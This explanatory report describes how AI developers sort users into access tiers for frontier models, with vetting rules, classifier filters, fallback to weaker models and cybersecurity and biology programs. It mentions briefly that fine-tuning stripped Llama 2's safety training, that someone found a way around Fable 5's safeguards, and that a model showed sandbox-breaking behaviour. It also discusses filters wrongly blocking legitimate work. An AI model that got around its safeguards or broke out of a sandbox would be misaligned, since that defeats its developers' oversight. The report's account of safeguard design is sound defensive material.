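# Access tiers for frontier AI models: vetting, documentation and safety review

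## Who can use which version of a frontier model

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, now sort their users into several access tiers. Users in the same tier get the same version of a model under the same conditions. Most people and businesses get a version with strict safeguards that stop or limit harmful use, such as training the model to refuse some requests and automatically filtering others. Security teams and biologists who pass a check can get a version that answers more requests.

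The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but anyone can use Fable, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A user who asks for such work gets an answer from a less capable Claude model instead.

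Companies sort people this way because much of the work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which a programmer can do to fix the code and an intruder can do to attack it. Both may word the request identically, so the company looks at who is asking.

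### Hosted and downloadable models

A provider can give users different levels of access only if it controls the machines that run the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. A person types a request into an app, or a program sends one through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call another. The servers check what the account may use, run filters on the request, run the model and send the user the answer, but never the weights.

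Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider, which can intervene or change the rules overnight. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can still do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or retire the model. Providers routinely retire models. OpenAI, for instance, will remove a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027. Providers can also withdraw models without warning. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within days of their release. Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It later restored them.

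Customers often reach a hosted model through a third company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude on their cloud platforms, but Anthropic's permissions apply there only if the customer links the cloud account to its approval, according to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. On Amazon's platform, Bedrock, even approved customers have to wait for a monitoring system that Anthropic has not yet made generally available.

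An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses all control over a downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples), remove its refusals, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is now an old model and the cost for a current one may well differ, but the attack needs nothing from the developer except the weights.

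*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the moment of use and concludes that fine-tuning removes the ones inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. For example, a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can still keep logs and close accounts, though a determined customer can move the model file elsewhere. For hosted models, the paper finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms already have some commercial basis in production, but that they hold up only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities.

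### The main kinds of program

Self-service developer access requires the least from users. Anthropic tells researchers they can use the Claude models through its API by creating an account on its developer site, without contacting the company first. Developers then pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word.

Enterprise contracts let administrators control which employees can use what, and give some customers zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and answers. The contracts do not in themselves loosen the safeguards. OpenAI states that neither a purchase nor a commercial agreement guarantees entry to Daybreak, its cybersecurity program. Even so, Help Net Security reported that Claude Enterprise customers whom Anthropic has never vetted for security work can use the restricted model Mythos 5.2 for one defensive job, inside Claude Security,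 a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes.

"Research access" can mean financial help or access for safety testing, depending on the program. The financial help goes mainly to scientists who want to use AI in their own fields. In August 2026, Anthropic opened 10,000 subscription seats for scientists for one year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. The head of a lab at an academic or nonprofit institution has to register and can then add the lab's other researchers. Labs that need more can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project through a program called AI for Science. Anthropic had extended that program to 20 foundations, institutions and research groups by late October (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). The subsidy pays for more use of the same product. When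 it launched the seats, Anthropic said biologists and chemists would still have to work with its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development questions.

Safety testers need access to the model or its safeguards before public release. Anthropic gave the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes several early versions of its classifiers, the separate automated systems that determine whether a request is blocked, so that their specialists could try to break them. The UK institute and two other outside organizations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

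Trusted access programs give approved users fewer restrictions in a risky field. Almost all documented programs cover cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic runs one for each and offers Mythos through both, according to its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other. Life scientists get safeguards suited to professional research, but all other safeguards stay in place, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI has Daybreak for security and a program for vetted life science organizations, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. It handles its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, separately. It also describes a special-access program for life science institutions, which apply through their account representative. Google's cybersecurity program is called Fairwind.

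### Three meanings of "tier"

Companies and their customers use "tier" to mean spending and rate limits, product plans, or permission to use risky abilities. The three are easy to confuse because one account has all of them.

Spending and rate limits set how much an account can use. A developer's account typically has limits on requests per minute and monthly spending, which the provider raises as the account builds a payment history. Product plans, such as Anthropic's Free, Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise, bundle features and usage at different prices. Whether a plan includes a model can depend on computing capacity alone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in several subscription plans for about two weeks. It planned to charge subscribers extra for the model after that, without vetting them, until it had enough capacity to include it again.

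Of the three, only permission to use risky abilities depends on trust. Money alone can buy the other two, but not this permission. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company can spend millions on the API and still run into Fable's filters every day, while a freelance bug hunter on the Pro plan can get permission for security work that those filters would block.

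A customer's plan can determine which permissions they may request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is closed to Free plan users. Pro, Max and Team customers can apply for its lowest level, and only Enterprise and API customers can apply for the two above it.

### Programs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The rules below were current in early December 2026. The companies revise them often, in some cases monthly. Details of Google's program come from Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* and from *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* by its security vice president, Flynn (2026).

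| Company | Program | Who may apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General access (Fable 5.2) | Anyone; no application | The full model for most work; a weaker Claude model answers high-risk security and most biology research requests |
| Anthropic | Team plan for scientists; AI for Science | Lab heads at academic or nonprofit institutions for seats; any researcher for credits | Free or cheaper use; no looser safeguards |
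| Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations, on any paid plan | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program: Red Team Access | Organizations on Enterprise or API; up to 75 users | The same models for authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic | Cyber Verification Program: Specialized Access | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | The same models for the highest-risk authorized testing |
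| Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers | Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, enterprises, governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier mainline models |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra; the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |
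| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations whose mission fits the research | Mainline models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI | Special access for life science research | Institutions, through an OpenAI account representative | More detailed answers on dual-use topics; weapons-related requests stay blocked |
| Flynn | CodeMender with public models | Any Google Cloud customer | An agent that finds and fixes flaws in code, running on generally available models |
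| Google DeepMind | Fairwind Program | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and other partners, through their Google Cloud account team | Gemini models specialized for cybersecurity, also usable in CodeMender |

Anthropic's entry level mainly limits which tasks a researcher can do, while OpenAI's also limits which models it covers. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, but only for defensive tasks. With Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards until an organization has approval for Red. Google reserves its specialized models for Fairwind partners and offers everyone else its ordinary ones.

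The clearest evidence of what each access level changes in practice is a test Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The test, CyScenarioBench, measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times at each access level. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 of the 50 attempts, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, nothing was blocked and the model completed 34 of the 50, about the same as its 67.6% success rate with no safeguards. On this evidence, the largest change is between Defense and Red Team Access. The test cannot distinguish Red Team from Specialized Access, because Red Team users already reach the unrestricted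 score, and it does not measure how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate defensive work.

### From structured access to the programs of 2026

The idea predates the programs, as Toby Shevlane described "structured access" in 2022. Under this approach, a developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. Toh and Jain place this among several proposals that rejected a simple choice between open and closed models. Another, by Irene Solaiman, treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Structured access is a way for developers to keep control of a model, but it doesn't specify which users should get what access.

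In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organizations that used its API. Someone from the organization had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the measure a "baby step" and noted that criminals can hijack a verified user's login. The provider also learns little from an ID check about the person's work.

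On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot that loosened restrictions based on both identity and trust. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, with automatic monitors that it expected to interfere with some legitimate security work. The pilot was meant to reduce that interference. Teams that needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only program.

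Anthropic went further in April. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and software infrastructure providers, in an effort called Project Glasswing, and offered no public version. In June it replaced that arrangement by releasing Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic could now restrict the risky abilities without withholding the whole model. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized model. The Fairwind Program followed on September 2 with a newer model, and Flynn counted more than 650 partners at launch.

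Over the autumn, Anthropic moved from giving access to a chosen list toward taking open applications. It had already added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes. Until October 6, its Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. On that date, Anthropic split the program into the three levels in the table and added Mythos to all of them.

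Each company set these access rules for itself. In the fall of 2026, Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation proposed a general scheme that regulators or an independent standards body would run. Access should narrow, under their proposal, as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow. The "AI for Learning" tier would cover deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" would serve research and business, with requirements for registration, identity checks and record-keeping that tighten as the models become more capable. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would be available only to vetted organizations for vetted purposes, with complete logs and no public weights.

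To assign a system to a tier, a regulator would rate its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates. A system that runs for long periods with authority to act on the outside world would tend to go in the frontier tier even if its other ratings were modest.

The scheme states the principle usefully, but it fits awkwardly with how companies now work. Toh and Jain assign tiers to systems, while Anthropic assigns users to different configurations of one system, each made up of a model and its safeguards. Fable 5.2's capability alone would almost certainly place it in the frontier tier, which is for vetted organizations, yet anyone can sign up for Fable today. A regulator could avoid this conflict by rating Fable with its filters on, as a separate system from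 Mythos, but the proposal does not clearly provide for that. Under its rules, good safeguards widen access within a tier but do not move a system to a lower one, so on a plain reading Fable's general release would have to end.

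## How the same model is made more or less restricted

Companies restrict access in four main ways. They can put different filters around one model, reserve a specialized model for approved users, sell the results of a model's work without letting customers instruct it, or release a model to some users before others. For cybersecurity, Anthropic relies mainly on filters, while OpenAI also has specialized models.

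### One model with different filters

Because Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one set of weights, they have the same knowledge and the same trained tendency to refuse some requests. They differ in the filters that check conversations as they happen. Anthropic can loosen these filters for one field at a time, so the cybersecurity filters still apply to approved biologists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes a cybersecurity check with two stages. (A system card is the public report a developer issues with a model on its abilities, tests and risks.) A model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the subject of the conversation. A probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in these numbers, screens all traffic for anything that seems related to cybersecurity. This takes little extra computing,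 because the model produces the activations anyway.

The flagged traffic then goes to a classifier, in this case a second language model that Anthropic trained to recognize harmful exchanges. The system uses both the classifier's output and the probe's result to determine whether to block the conversation. A request to fix a login page may well reach the classifier and pass, but a request for a recipe should never get that far.

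To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges and added variations that resembled the jailbreaks it worried about most. (A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards.) It then added attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works by itself for many steps, because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

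On most interfaces, a blocked request to Fable goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice about the switch. This is called fallback. Anthropic argued in June that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. It initially planned to limit help with some AI development work without telling users, but backed down after researchers objected, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded.

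Fallback largely removes Fable's advantage in offensive security work. On every cybersecurity benchmark Anthropic tried, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reported no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable.

The biology filter is much less selective. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, it began sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced malicious actors might use the model for dangerous research and because the models had become better at practical laboratory science.

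Its example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without specific training for the task, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the individual questions involved may look ordinary. Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had since changed the fallback for biology to the newer Opus 5.

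A third group of classifiers looks for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When Fable 5 launched, requests flagged by these classifiers went to Opus 4.8 instead.

Even without vetting, how people reach the model affects how restricted it is. In its Claude app, Anthropic adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. With the filters off, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful test requests through the API and 99.53% in the app, where the system prompt applied. A developer who uses the API without writing a system prompt gets a somewhat less careful model from the same weights.

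### Four categories of cyber activity

The classifiers need a rule for what to block. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the June withdrawal, it published a list of activities, grouped into four categories. The last column below shows how Anthropic intended to treat each category for the public at that time.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software | Block |
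| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; testing industrial control systems; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; fixing known flaws; responding to an attack; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

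Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited category if it is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, although defenders regularly use some of these techniques too. The scheme does not cover fraud, game cheating or automated captcha solving. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful.

Vetting matters most for high-risk dual-use work, because the classifier can't determine from a conversation whether a penetration tester has the system owner's permission. Anthropic said it would block such work in Fable 5 until it could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

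Approval probably also opens part of the prohibited category. Anthropic bans some activities at every level of its Cyber Verification Program, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Red Team Access explicitly covers developing offensive tools, and the list of banned activities does not include malware development or antivirus evasion. But Anthropic does not present the list as complete, so an applicant who needs to do either should ask first.

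The border between the two dual-use categories moves as other companies' models improve. Under Fable 5's rule for finding vulnerabilities, a flaw that only Fable could find was high-risk, but it became low-risk once several widely available competing models could find it. Anthropic reasoned that blocking Fable would then mostly hurt people who want to fix the flaw.

Even with clear categories, a classifier makes mistakes near the borders, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. The classifier then blocks even requests that are probably harmless, unless they look very clearly safe. A wider margin stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because that model had become more capable at cyberattacks.

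### The same request from two users

If a programmer with no special approval gives Fable 5.1 the source code of a web server and asks it to find security flaws, the probe should flag the request as related to cybersecurity. The classifier should then let the request through, because Anthropic allows flaw-finding in source code at all access levels, and Fable answers. If the programmer then asks for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, the classifier should block the request and Opus 4.8 takes over.

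If the programmer has only the compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs, the classifier should block the request even if the wording is the same. The request then goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own cybersecurity safeguards, so the programmer may not get a full answer there either.

Anthropic distinguishes source code from compiled programs because people who defend a program usually have its source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. But a hospital may want to test software it bought without the source code, and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source project. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule blocks some innocent work on compiled programs.

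An approved user gets the same answer to the source-code request as the public, but the answer for the compiled program depends on the user's level. Anthropic's summaries of Defense Access and Red Team Access do not mention searching for new flaws in compiled programs. It seems safer to assume that this requires Red Team Access, since Defense Access leaves most offensive work blocked. A researcher with Defense Access could still study compiled malware, because that level includes malware analysis.

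The rule for source code was different in June. Fable 5 was supposed to find ordinary flaws and leave out those that only top experts or the most capable models could find. This rule is hard to enforce, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before finding it. It is much easier to check whether the user has supplied source code or a compiled program.

Anthropic checked how the change worked by sampling real requests for help finding vulnerabilities and having a language model sort them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the source-code requests than Fable 5, and about as many as Opus 5 did at its launch. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model with its own safeguards, let through some compiled-program requests it should have blocked.

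### Specialized models and the Daybreak table

A company can also give approved users a different model. OpenAI does this within Daybreak with its Cyber models, which it describes as specialized for cybersecurity. Only users approved for the Cyber models can access them. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the company trained them, so it is unclear how much they differ from its ordinary models, which it calls mainline models.

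Daybreak combines these models with looser safeguards on mainline models. OpenAI sets out three levels of access. The Standard level applies to users without approval and to approved users who have not turned on Daybreak.

| Models | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other supported earlier mainline models; GPT-6 Luna; GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
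| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, only for customers who already have access |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
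| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

As an exception to the middle column, an employee with Blue can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra if the employer's workspace has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue gets the standard safeguards on the same model.

OpenAI recommends the Blue level for tasks such as analyzing malware, reviewing code and checking that a patch works, and the Red level for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Standard access already covers secure code review and patching, so a team that mainly fixes its own software may not need approval.

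OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on by default, even after approving an organization for looser ones. An administrator first has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or for a particular API project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the employee then turns on a switch before making a request. A developer using the API instead adds a setting to the request. If someone skips one of these steps, the organization gets standard refusals and may wrongly conclude that its approval has failed.

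This arrangement keeps the looser safeguards away from the organization's own customers. A software company might use the same OpenAI account for a public chatbot and an internal security team. If approval applied to the whole account, anyone using the chatbot could also get the looser safeguards approved for the security team. OpenAI forbids that use of Daybreak and tells customers to enable it only for internal projects.

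Anthropic similarly requires administrators at larger customers to assign its cybersecurity program to a role or workspace, and in its developer console they cannot choose the default workspace. On Pro, Max and Team plans, though, approved access turns on automatically. On a Team plan it applies to every user, so a company that wants only its security staff to have access needs a different plan.

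OpenAI has developers choose a permission and a model separately. A developer who selects the Daybreak Red permission but leaves the model set to GPT-6.2 Astra gets Astra with fewer refusals. To use GPT-5.6 Cyber, the developer has to name that model in the request.

There is little public evidence on whether a specialized model works better than a general one with its filters loosened. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage cyber operations. But each company's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is stronger.

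### Selling results instead of access to the model

A company can let customers benefit from a model without letting them give it instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

In Claude Security, an Enterprise customer selects some of its own code, and Mythos scans it for vulnerabilities. For each flaw, the customer receives a standard category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must review and approve every patch before it takes effect. The customer pays for the tokens the scan uses, with no separate charge for the product.

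The scan does not give the customer access to Mythos outside the scan. If an employee opens a finding in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to fix it, the tool uses whichever models the organization already has. Mythos may therefore find a flaw that Fable helps fix. Fable's filters should allow this, since fixing known flaws falls in the benign category.

Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products. A hospital that already uses such a product could get better alerts or patches without knowing much about the model. Anthropic accepts applications for products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, and for services in which a security firm's staff use Claude and review the results before delivering them. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

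Limiting the output does not remove all the risk. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch, as Anthropic notes, and a list of unfixed flaws could be even more useful to them. Claude Security is therefore safest when customers scan only code they own, as Anthropic intends. A customer who scanned someone else's open-source software could learn of flaws before its maintainers did, but would still have to write any exploit without Mythos.

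A fixed product can scan code well because the task has a clear input and a clear result. Penetration testing needs direct access to a model because the tester has to try something, see how the system responds and then choose the next step.

### Giving some users a head start

In a staged release, some users get access before others. Members of Project Glasswing, for example, had a Mythos model about two months before Fable 5 reached the public. Anthropic said the purpose was to let defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

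The head start helps only if defenders fix the flaws in time. A model may find a flaw in minutes, but the software's owner still has to write a patch, test it and get users to install it. The model's developer also can't control how long the head start lasts, since a competitor may release an equally capable model at any time.

Companies can also loosen safeguards in stages. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, approved life scientists could use it with looser biology safeguards. Security teams in the Cyber Verification Program had to wait until October 6, and Anthropic recommended the less capable Opus 5 to them until then. Similarly, the Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak loosens safeguards on older mainline models but not on the newest ones. OpenAI has not promised that GPT-6.2 Astra will move down to Blue as it ages.

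### What the filters cost legitimate users

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including those that correctly stopped a harmful request, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions the filters wrongly disrupted.

Fallback rates also vary widely between users. Someone who uses Fable to edit marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a biologist may see one in most sessions. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus, though he still considered Fable obviously the best model available. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* also reported sharp criticism of the model's filters, price and data retention rules.

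Most mistaken blocks probably come from the filters rather than the model, and Anthropic can adjust the filters without retraining the model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the filters off, using requests on sensitive subjects that were appropriate to answer. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% in the Claude app.

Later versions of Fable block less. Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In early testing of Fable 5.2, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters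 of them with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. But the drop in blocks doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes, because a company can also reduce blocks by allowing more kinds of work, as Anthropic did with source-code scanning in Fable 5.1.

The remaining loss in performance may be small for general scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. It lists only the Mythos scores for protein design and cybersecurity, where one would expect the largest gaps. Anthropic also warns approved security teams that its filters may still block work that their access level allows.

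Anthropic admitted in June that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It said it had accepted this to release the model sooner, and promised to reduce mistaken blocks afterward.

But pressure can also lead Anthropic to tighten a model's restrictions. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Even so, it worked with the US government and trained a new classifier to block the behavior.

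The fallback limits the harm to legitimate users, but less than it did at first. In June, Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's second most capable model, so a blocked user would have gained little by choosing another model. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, yet Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Someone whose harmless request triggers the filter may get a better answer by selecting a newer Opus model.

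## How applicants are checked

A filter can't detect whether a user has permission for risky work, so companies check who the user is before loosening the filter. The lightest check requires a working payment method, and the heaviest is a case-by-case review with no set deadline.

Applicants supply proof, attestations or both. Proof is something the company can check for itself, such as a passport or an entry in a public register. An attestation is a signed statement by the applicant, for example that it runs background checks on its staff.

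### From a payment method to case-by-case review

Most people who want looser cybersecurity safeguards need a paid account before they can apply. Anthropic requires a paid plan or an API account with billing set up. OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak to have an eligible paid plan, but buying one does not guarantee access. A payment card gives the company a billing name but is poor evidence of what the person does for a living.

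The next step up is a government ID. Both companies want the original physical document and may also ask for a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* excludes scans, digital driver's licenses, student cards and company badges, and limits each person to verifying one account or organization. The limit was looser in April 2025, when the same ID could verify another organization after 90 days.

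OpenAI probably has reasons besides safety for these ID checks. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, from the research firm Forrester, suggests that OpenAI also wanted to enforce its rate limits and protect its models from intellectual property theft. Forrester expected one clear safety benefit: if a harmful exchange gets past the filters, OpenAI can connect it to a real person.

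When an organization applies, the companies also check that the business exists. Anthropic asks for the business's legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare such details with official registration or tax records, screen the business for compliance risks, and ask for evidence that the applicant is authorized to act for it. But a registered business may have no staff or customers, so for riskier work the companies may also want proof of professional activity, such as an accreditation or a test report. Specialized Access and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's biology model, involve a closer review of the organization and its plans.

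The table shows the main evidence for each program and the target time for a decision, as of early December 2026. "None given" means that the company gives no target on its application and help pages for the program.

| Program | Main evidence | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | ID, plus business details for organizations; description of security work | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | The same, plus proof of professional testing work | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
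| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems; work that Red Team Access does not allow | No set target |
| Anthropic: approval to serve clients | How the service or product works and who uses it | About one week |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue for individuals | Paid plan, ID and a hardware security key | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Red for businesses | Intake form, business check and suitability review | None given |
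| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and research purpose | None given |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organizational check, research plans and governance | None given |
| Anthropic: AI for Science | Research proposal and biosecurity assessment | Monthly review, on the first Monday |

Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider have to wait about five more business days for Mythos after Anthropic approves them.

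### Anthropic's three levels

Applicants for Defense Access pass the identity or business check, describe their security work, attest to some basic account security and accept the terms. They don't need a certificate or work sample. This is a light check for access to Anthropic's strongest security model, even with most offensive work still blocked.

The evidence needed for Red Team Access depends on the kind of organization applying. Several accepted proofs involve CVEs, the entries in a public catalog of known software flaws. A CVE entry can credit whoever found the flaw, and organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities can issue the catalog numbers.

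| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| Security or penetration testing firm | One of these, in the firm's own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority; full membership in FIRST, an association of security response teams; a recent CVE credit; a testing accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm with none of those proofs | All of these: business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two testers with offensive security certifications; a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months |
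| In-house team | Proof of the employer's security program; the team's name, lead and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certifications, public work or a redacted test report |
| Government team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

To prove that it has a security program, an employer can submit a current ISO 27001 certificate, an auditor's SOC 2 Type II report, the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, or evidence of a bug bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least 12 months. Meeting the requirements in the table does not guarantee approval.

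Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a link to a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's, so a tester's personal CVE credit may not help a firm whose name is missing from the entry.

Red Team applicants also attest to six security controls, including background checks. Once Anthropic approves the organization, an administrator can add people from the team named in the application, up to the program's limit, without applying again. Anthropic thus leaves much of the checking of individual testers to their employer.

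For Specialized Access, an organization has to show that it has permission to test systems such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. It also has to describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

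Applying for too high a level causes little delay. If the organization already qualifies for a lower level, Anthropic grants that one while it reviews the rest of the application. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it, and approval doesn't carry over to their other accounts. A company that applies from its Claude account when its testers use the developer console will have to apply again.

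### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

When an individual applies for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI checks the person's plan and account security before letting them start the ID check. It doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Some individuals have Red as an exception, but others can't apply for it.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for businesses. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Persona, an identity verification company, then emails the contact named on the form to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. After that, OpenAI checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether the business can have Blue, Red or both. Qualifying for Blue does not mean qualifying for Red. Governments have their own application form.

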